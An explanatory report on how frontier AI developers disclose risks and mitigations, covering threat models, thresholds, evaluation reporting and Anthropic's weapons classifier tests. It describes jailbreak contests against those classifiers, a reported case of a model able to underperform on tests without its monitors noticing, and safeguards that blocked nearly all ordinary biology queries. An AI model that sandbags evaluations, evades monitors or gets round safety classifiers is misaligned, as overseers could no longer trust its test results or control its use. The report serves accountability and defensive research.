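# Transparency about frontier AI risks and mitigations, and what it shows about a developer's risk management

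## What are risk and mitigation disclosures, and why do outsiders need them?

Risk and mitigation disclosures are documents in which AI companies describe the severe harms their models could cause and the measures they take against those harms. Most come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The documents cover harms from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, AI systems that work against the people in charge of them, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Companies began to publish these documents voluntarily in 2023, and some jurisdictions now require them by law.

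Anyone who wants to judge a developer needs to know how its mitigations relate to the risks, because separate lists of each don't show whether any of the mitigations address any of the risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) treats information about risks, mitigations and "how the two interrelate" as the foundation for understanding how developers manage risk.

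### What the developer knows

A frontier developer tests its models, sees the results and decides which safeguards apply to which users, while outsiders see only the product. A hospital that buys access to a model cannot find out by using it how it performed in weapons-related tests, and neither can the developer's investors. Independent researchers can test the released version, usually with its safeguards on, but not unreleased models. Most officials know no more than these researchers unless a law or an agreement gives them access.

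In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic revealed that it had an internal model, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was also less confident in its assessment of this model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer showed gains in capability. Without this disclosure, outsiders would have needed a leak to learn that the model existed, and would have been even less likely to learn that Anthropic was having trouble measuring its capabilities.

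Older industries show what can follow from such a gap. Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking does harm, yet from 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted the course of global warming fairly well, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, and the comparison does not depend on motives, because when the seller of a product also holds the best evidence of its dangers, the public learns what the seller chooses to release. AI is harder for outsiders to study in one respect, since epidemiologists in the 1950s could count lung cancers without help from cigarette makers, but nobody outside can study a model that runs only on its developer's computers without the developer's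 help.

A firm that builds a product on someone else's model can also use this information to decide which safeguards to add. Governments are better at buying AI systems, and at writing and enforcing rules for them, if they know what developers actually do. Bommasani and colleagues often favor public disclosure over disclosure to officials alone, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a technology's harms.

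### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a model knows a great deal of biology, and someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to use it to make a biological weapon. The *risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. This description is too broad for a developer to know what to test or block.

A *threat model* specifies who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and with what result. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the threat model for this case concerns individuals or small groups with limited resources who use AI models to gain access to chemical or biological weapons. A government laboratory with specialist staff would require a separate threat model because it would need different help from an AI model.

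A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer says that it needs stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at the point where a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that other companies define the threshold differently. OpenAI asked whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asked whether the help would add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Laboratory-style tests address OpenAI's question fairly directly, but answering Google DeepMind's also requires an estimate of how many people would try and how many would succeed. Two companies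 can therefore honestly disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, even when their test results are similar.

Models now cross these thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Cybersecurity has its own thresholds, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at its "Critical" level for the first time.

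Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer can no longer rely on it lacking dangerous knowledge. Even if an attack is unlikely, the developer then needs *mitigations*, measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. For the weapons example, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also vets the users it exempts from the classifiers, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and guards the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) against theft. Some mitigations block harmless requests too. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because a dangerous request can look like ordinary research.

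How much a mitigation achieves depends on its *coverage* (the share of models, users and uses it applies to) and its *effectiveness* (how much it reduces harm where it applies). For example, a hypothetical filter might run on 90 percent of a model's traffic and stop 95 percent of the dangerous requests it screens. If attackers spread their requests evenly across the traffic, the filter stops about 86 percent of them (0.90 × 0.95). But attackers look for gaps, and the filter stops none of the requests they send through the unfiltered 10 percent.

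*Residual risk* is, in the words of Anthropic's policy, "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". This is the risk that matters to the public, and it does not depend on capability alone. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, as Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations must apply for access. The two releases therefore have the same capabilities but can differ in residual risk. It is not obvious which carries more, because Mythos has weaker safeguards but far fewer users, whom Anthropic has checked.

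### The documents

Four kinds of document carry this information. Their names vary from company to company, and their contents overlap.

| Document | When it appears | What a reader can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ahead of the models it governs, with revisions | Which severe risks the developer tracks, and what it plans to do as models become more capable |
| System card (or model card) | With the release of a model | What tests of this model found, and which safeguards come with it |
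| Risk report | On a schedule | How much risk remains across the developer's models, mitigations included |
| Safety case | Before a decision, such as a training run or a release | Why the developer believes that a system is safe enough for a stated use |

A safety framework is a plan, and the company that wrote it can revise it. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and its ninth, version 3.4, in July 2026. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. All twelve described measures to prevent misuse of released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. A company may also have more than one framework. For example, OpenAI (2026) added a document explaining how its practices fit new laws and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions.

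System cards cover particular models and focus on what those models can do. In 2026, Anthropic introduced risk reports, which have a broader scope. It publishes one every three to six months, assessing its safeguards as well as its models, including some that it uses only internally. A summary table in the February report lists the threat model, the model's abilities, the mitigations and an overall rating for each danger. The report rated the danger from a novice with a known weapon "very low but not negligible". However, Anthropic itself chooses the evidence and assigns the ratings. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

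Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where an operator has to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, since each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. Risk reports are already starting to resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument about misaligned models (models whose aims depart from what their developer intended) in eight numbered claims, then lists ways the argument might fail.

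### Disclosure, management and safety

Extensive disclosure, good risk management and safe models are separate things that are easy to confuse. A developer can have any one of them without the other two.

Anthropic's August report spends more than sixty pages on misaligned models alone, so a reader who scored companies by how much they publish would rank Anthropic highly. In the same report, the company candidly disclosed a failure of risk management. Its weapons classifiers had not run on some of its traffic between May 2025 and April 2026, a gap that covered 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). If another company tested carefully and built strong safeguards but published nothing, outsiders could not tell it apart from a company that had done neither.

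A model can be safe simply because it is weak. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of novel biological and chemical weapons as low, though with substantial uncertainty. It based this rating on its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to help a well-resourced team. The only current mitigation in its summary was continued monitoring of capabilities. A careless developer with a weak model has the same protection, but may lose it with the next model it trains.

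Good management does not guarantee safety either. Anthropic promises to maintain its weapons safeguards but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. It also separates the measures it will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry needs. It does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone, arguing that if a cautious company stops, less cautious ones may continue without it. A developer could therefore keep all its promises and still run models that pose a significant risk.

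Some scholars fear that a focus on openness will end in "transparency washing", where companies publish more but change nothing else. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency is only a means to an end. They propose making disclosures public, so that many groups can act on them, and deciding in advance how to use the information. This is reasonable, but it requires a good deal of work from readers.

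### How the practice arose

Much of the vocabulary dates from the autumn of 2023, when Britain was preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described nine kinds of practice that companies could adopt voluntarily. One was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular mitigations at each threshold, and then assesses the residual risk to see whether further mitigations are needed. The government wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one.

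At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to parts of this menu. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risks below that point. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. The companies judge when the exception applies. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said the commitments were needed because the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models.

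The California Report followed in June 2025, at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an AI safety bill the year before. Its principle is "trust but verify". Developers know their models best, so they should explain the risks and how they handle them. Verification has to come from other sources, namely outside testers whom companies may not threaten with bans or lawsuits, employees who can report wrongdoing without losing their jobs, and reports of harm after release. California based its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, on this principle, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

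## What should a developer disclose about the risks it has identified?

A developer should disclose the risks it considered, a threat model for each, its threshold and the level of risk it will accept, its tests and their results, its uncertainty, and the risks it left out. A gap in any of these makes the others harder to use. For example, a score on a biology test means little unless the reader knows which threat the test is about.

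### The list of risks and the threat models

Safety frameworks cover only a few of the harms AI could cause. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, described how developers choose these harms. A risk is best suited to a framework when the model increases the danger more than existing tools such as search engines do, and when there is a credible path to harm that would be severe and widespread and could be sudden or irreversible.

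Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cover biological weapons, but the frameworks differ in which other risks they list. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Meta's lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. From the lists alone, a reader cannot tell whether Meta examined manipulation and decided to leave it out or never examined it.

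The developer should therefore publish its method for finding risks along with its list of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) recommends a risk register that records the scope, assumptions, methods used to find risks, and changes over time. Older industries have several such methods. In one, engineers apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process to find ways it could depart from its design. In another, they start from an accident and work backward to possible causes. For biological weapons, working backward from an attack would show where an attacker needs help, while working forward from the model's capabilities might reveal a route that nobody had linked to weapons. Unless the developer describes its method, outsiders can't judge whether it considered only a chatbot that gives advice or also a model connected to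 laboratory equipment.

The threat model has to be specific enough to test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer must state the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI abilities that would help. Their sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, and they assume that specialised laboratory technique is a major obstacle for them. Given that assumption, a test of laboratory troubleshooting is much more relevant than a quiz on textbook facts.

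Many developers leave the attacker's skill level out of their risk descriptions, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Skill matters because the same answer from a model might save an expert months but be useless to a novice who can't carry it out. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a developer should also identify the bottleneck that the model removes and the physical constraints that remain. Someone with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and time.

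### How much risk the developer will accept

The amount of risk that may remain after a developer adds stronger protection depends on its *risk tolerance*, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as "the level of risk an organisation is willing to take on". A capability threshold does not specify this amount.

Other industries set numerical limits on the risk they will tolerate. As Ziosi and colleagues recount, US aviation rules limit the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly describe their risk tolerance in words. The Frontier Model Forum quotes OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon's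 that they "appropriately mitigate" it. Of the five companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), only xAI earned any credit for expressing its tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability.

Suppose a developer announces that its model can help novices make a biological weapon, but that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. One reader may take this to mean a one in 1,000 chance per year of an attack using the model, and another a one in a million chance. Because the announcement doesn't define "sufficiently", neither reader can ever show that the developer exceeded its limit.

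Developers can fairly reply that they have no record of past AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate the odds of an attack, so any figure would come largely from expert opinion. But publishing a rough range and the reasoning behind it would still give critics something to dispute. Severity is easier to quantify than probability. Britain's National Risk Register, for instance, counts more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic.

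### Absolute and marginal risk

*Absolute risk* is the total risk, such as the chance that anyone carries out a major biological attack this year. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identifies four possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

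Measuring marginal risk isolates what the developer contributes, and it is usually easier than measuring total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to give reliable totals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to do it. Analysts first estimate how each part of an attack scenario would go without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert reviewers. They then estimate how much the models change each part. The method is harder to apply to a loss of control over AI, because without AI there is no such risk to compare it with.

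The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Imagine that the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 1 percent without AI, that each new model adds 0.2 percentage points, and that developers regard an increase of more than 0.5 points as unacceptable. These numbers are invented:

| Latest model | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the previous model | Increase over a world without AI |
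|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| B | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| C | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |

Model C is over the limit when compared with a world without AI, but well under it when compared with model B. Every later model that adds the same amount is also well under the limit when compared with the one before it, even after the total chance has doubled or tripled. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the overall risk could grow exponentially if developers use existing models as the baseline.

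Williams and colleagues found that in October 2025 at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with rivals. The reasoning is that strong safeguards on a developer's own model achieve little if a terrorist can already use a rival's unprotected model. But this holds only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions, especially the last, since two models may have different strengths. A developer also rarely knows how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work.

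Meta's critical threshold applies only if an attack "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, an attacker could use either one, so on a literal reading neither model would meet the definition.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum argues that it could put careful developers at a disadvantage while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The simplest remedy is to publish both figures, along with the baseline and its date. Developers should state the increase in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

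### What makes a test result interpretable

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's performance, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation of the results. A report can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could score highly by describing a bad test well, but experts could then see that the test was bad.

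*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were each met in part or in full by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. The sample is small and dates from early 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving, but their cases still show how a missing detail can mislead.

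A developer should disclose human scores alongside its model's test scores. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. One of these comparisons was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test, so a developer should also disclose who the humans were, how much time and help they had, and whether they answered the same questions.

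The format of a test's questions can also affect whether it shows improvement from one model to the next. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one answer from several. The test's designers later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent.

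A developer should disclose how hard its testers tried to get the best performance from a model. A model may do much better with several attempts, a search tool, more time to reason or extra training on the task, so a low score from a single attempt without tools is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could achieve. None of the three reports described these conditions in full. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold such details for fear of helping attackers or competitors. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body that vouches for them publicly.

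Readers need to know which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active and how often the model refused. A model that refuses to answer questions about weapons can get the same score as one that can't answer them, but an attacker who gets around the refusals can get the first model's answers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards may not score higher. On two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed them also damaged its performance.

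A developer should disclose what test result it would have counted as dangerous. In one of STREAM's sample texts, the developer decides in advance that a score below 60 percent, the level of human novices, is strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory. If the developer chooses the cut-off after seeing the score, readers can't rule out that it chose one that made the model look safe.

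None of the three reports stated concretely which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Developers often prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which is hard to reduce to a rule. Reed and colleagues accept this but still want developers to publish, in advance, examples of results that would indicate a higher level of risk. The list would not have to bind the developer, but it would let readers see if the developer changed its mind.

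This matters more now that easy tests can no longer rule out serious risks from the strongest models. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help novices with known weapons, so the dispute is about whether they can replace or greatly speed up experts. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), by outside researchers, found that the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May 2026. The reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people, and support independent risk assessments.

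A developer should disclose whether the model recognised the test, because a model that does may behave differently from how it behaves in ordinary use. It may even underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing. OpenAI designed the tests to push Astra to evade monitoring, so they do not show that it does so unprompted. But they weaken the case for trusting a low score, because the usual check for sandbagging is to read the model's written reasoning, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there.

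A developer should report how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, how the developer checked for this, and whether making the test more realistic changed the results. Without this information, an outsider who sees a low score on a weapons test can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or withheld it. STREAM's first version has no criterion that covers this problem.

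### Uncertainty

Some uncertainty in test results comes from chance. STREAM requires a developer to give a margin of error and, for full credit, the number of times it ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues also expect the best result to be informative alongside the average. In one of their invented examples, a model averages 47 percent but reaches 69 percent in its best run. Which figure to emphasise depends on the threat model. The best result matters more for an expert, who might generate many answers and pick out the good one, than for a novice, who might not recognise it.

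Running a test more times doesn't reduce uncertainty about what its results mean for the real world. A developer can address that uncertainty only by explaining its judgement, including any serious disagreement among its staff or advisers. STREAM also requires the developer to state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since a team with two days may miss something that a team with two weeks would catch.

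A developer should report inconclusive test results as inconclusive. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that it could not "definitively rule out" that most of the models it tested had reached its middle zone of biological and chemical risk. This is more informative than "not dangerous", which could mean either that the tests ruled out the danger or that they were inconclusive.

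Uncertainty can also be a reason to raise a risk rating. In 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change, discussed in its August risk report, to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Such a revision can affect other ratings, because developers often assess a new model by comparing it with one they have already assessed. In July, for instance, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had rated "very low". Such comparisons save work, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the later one, so readers need to know which ratings depend on which.

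### Risks left out, and risks nobody has thought of

A developer can list a risk and still not test for it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 prioritized biological risks and included none for chemical risks, although the company's policy at the time covered chemical weapons. A developer might defend such a choice by arguing that an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack. Publishing that reason would let chemists challenge it. If the developer instead reports only a reassuring verdict on "chemical and biological risk", readers may assume that the model passed tests for both.

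Developers will find it harder to disclose anything useful about dangers they haven't identified. Fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks help staff decide where to look, but may also lead them to stop looking elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that published catalogues of AI risks can seem more complete than they are. Databases of past incidents are also incomplete, because they rely largely on voluntary reports and don't cover anything that hasn't happened yet.

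Most industries learned about such dangers from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that this may not be good enough for AI, because some harms could be global or irreversible and leave no chance to learn. The Frontier Model Forum's requirement of a credible path to harm sensibly keeps out speculation, but it also favours dangers that someone has already worked out in detail.

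New dangers can also appear within a familiar category. A developer that thinks of biological risk as a model advising novices will test the advice its model gives. If customers connect that model to automated laboratories, it could do work that a novice could not, yet its score on those tests might not change. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks focus on what models can do, with less systematic coverage of the tools and settings involved in their use.

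A developer can disclose how it searches for risks it has not yet identified. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that some companies study how people use models after release and consult experts from fields outside the current risk categories. A useful disclosure would name the team responsible and explain what kind of finding prompts an investigation and who can add a risk to the list. It would also report which candidate risks the team considered since the last version and why it rejected them. An outside biologist could then see whether anyone had raised automated laboratories as a risk and what the developer decided.

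## What should a developer disclose about its mitigations?

For each mitigation, a developer should disclose what it does, where it applies, how well it worked and in which test, how it can fail, and what would make the developer strengthen or withdraw it. Readers can't work this out from a name such as "content filter".

### What mitigations act on

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. Only 101 of them, or 12 percent, are technical or security measures such as filters and protection against theft. The largest group, with 127 entries, is testing and auditing. Testing reduces risk only if the developer fixes the problems it finds, so a developer can list many tests and still have weak protection.

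Sorting mitigations by what they act on makes it easier to see how each could fail. Some act on the model's behaviour. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations describes limits to both. Much of the biology that could help an attacker also helps vaccine researchers, so removing all of it would make the model far less useful to them. Even then, the model may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. A model that refuses a direct request may still comply with a reworded one.

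Other mitigations control access. A developer can check who its users are, give trusted users more access than the general public, or release a model in stages. For example, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program vets biologists who want to use the less restricted Mythos. This works only if the vetting is good and the vetted users keep their accounts secure.

Filters and monitoring apply to how people use the model. Classifiers check for dangerous exchanges, and the developer decides how to respond to those they flag. It may block the answer, end the session, ask a person to review the exchange or, in severe cases, inform the police. For example, when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology.

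Physical locks, strict login rules and records of every copy protect the model's weights. Filters and access controls depend on this security, because a thief can run a stolen model on their own computers without those controls. Inside the company, developers can limit which systems a model can reach, require a person's approval for risky actions, and monitor what the model does.

Finally, some mitigations determine who decides on a release. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* lists vetoes over deployment and triggers that pause it among its examples. A veto can protect the public even when every filter is weak, because it keeps attackers from getting access to the model.

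### The five facts

If a developer writes only that it uses filters and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), readers can't tell how extensive either is. That description would fit a company that blocks a short list of words in one product and had two employees try to get past the filter for an afternoon, as well as one that screens every conversation and paid hundreds of outsiders to attack its filters for months. Saeri and colleagues note that red-teaming can involve many methods and many threats, and that there is little consensus on who should do it. The developer has also left out whether the red team succeeded.

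A useful description of a mitigation includes what it is not meant to stop. When Anthropic re-deployed Fable 5, it published a long list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. They should block ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. They should also block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems to find weaknesses, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts. They should allow debugging and malware analysis, although Anthropic expects some mistakes because it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably safe. Fraud that doesn't involve malware is outside their scope, so a bank worried about scams can see that Anthropic did not build these classifiers for that problem.

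To describe a filter's coverage, a developer should disclose what share of traffic the filter screens and whose traffic it skips. A filter that skips 10 percent of traffic, all of it from vetted hospitals, may leave less risk than one that skips 1 percent, all of it from anonymous users. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards lists what staff check before they exempt a user from the weapons classifiers: the organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with company policy and its information security. A developer should also explain how it checks its coverage, because it can be wrong, as Anthropic was about the contractor chats that The Next Web reported on.

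To show how effective a filter is, a developer needs to publish at least the share of attacks it stops and the share of harmless requests it blocks by mistake. The first figure means little without the second, because a filter that blocks everything stops every attack. The developer should also describe the test, including who attacked, for how long and with what access. The Frontier Model Forum adds that testing safeguards one at a time shows which of them is weak, while testing them together can expose failures that occur only in combination. The developer should therefore say which kind of test produced each number.

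No developer has perfect defences, so a report that lists no known failures should make readers doubt the testing. Failures differ greatly in severity, and Anthropic has proposed rating cybersecurity *jailbreaks* (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it.

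A jailbreak's severity level can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of one that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. A severity scale also helps readers interpret reassurances. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level, so this statement alone leaves open whether Anthropic found less severe ones.

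A developer should also state in advance what would make it change a mitigation, just as it should state which test results it would count as dangerous. For a filter, the trigger might be a jailbreak above a certain severity or a rise in the share of attacks that succeed. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Outsiders can judge whether such a pause ends for good reasons only if they know which results would justify ending it.

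### Anthropic's weapons classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published several tests of the classifiers that block requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main concern was a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that works across many forbidden questions. One answer rarely helps an attacker much, but someone with a universal jailbreak can ask about each step of making a weapon.

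*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 to anyone who got answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Nobody did, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of compute to run. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested a model with and without it against 10,000 computer-generated attacks.

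In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demo in which participants tried to get past its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight. One had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's technique to be borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

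*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the second generation of classifiers, which judge each answer together with the request that led to it instead of judging the two separately, as the earlier ones did. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This saves compute, and it means that a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

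| Test | Attacks | Result | Effect on harmless requests and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty on the prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Too many refusals, high running costs |
| Automated test, 2025 | 10,000 generated prompts | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points, computing costs up 23.7% |
| Public demo, 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak | Not part of the test |
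| Second generation, 2026 | 198,000 attempts, over 1,700 hours | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% of harmless queries refused, computing costs up about 1% |

The prototype's clean record is less impressive because the prototype refused too many requests to be practical. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions only one bug bounty, in which someone found one universal jailbreak. A reader who starts with that summary can't tell that there were two contests with different results.

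The 2025 and 2026 results also can't be compared directly, because they measure different things. In the 2025 automated test, 44 of every 1,000 generated attack prompts succeeded. In 2026, Anthropic reported 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries, which is the number of serious weaknesses human testers found, divided by all their attempts. The almost 9,000-fold difference therefore doesn't show how much the classifiers improved. A fairer measure of progress is Anthropic's finding that judging requests and answers together cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half.

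In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the very broad biology classifiers it had launched with Fable 5. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could be used for good or harm, but its announcement did not include how many harmful requests the classifier missed. Readers could therefore see how much the change helped ordinary users but could not tell whether it also helped attackers.

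### When a high block rate misleads

A block rate describes only the attacks in the test. Anthropic's 10,000 prompts included many of the most effective techniques of the time and some designed to get around classifiers, but a real attacker can invent new techniques and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.956⁵⁰). This is not an estimate of the danger, because real attempts are not independent and a single answer does not give an attacker a weapon. But it shows that a filter can block 95 percent of attacks and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

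Test conditions can also make a filter look worse than it is. In the 2025 demo, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. The grader made mistakes, and Anthropic calculated that 0.26 percent of submissions would have had a different result with better grading.

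Some successful jailbreaks are also less useful to attackers than others. Certain techniques lowered the model's score on a test of PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics from 74 percent to as little as 32 percent. Others lowered it less, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability. A block rate counts all successful jailbreaks equally, so a developer should also report how good the answers were.

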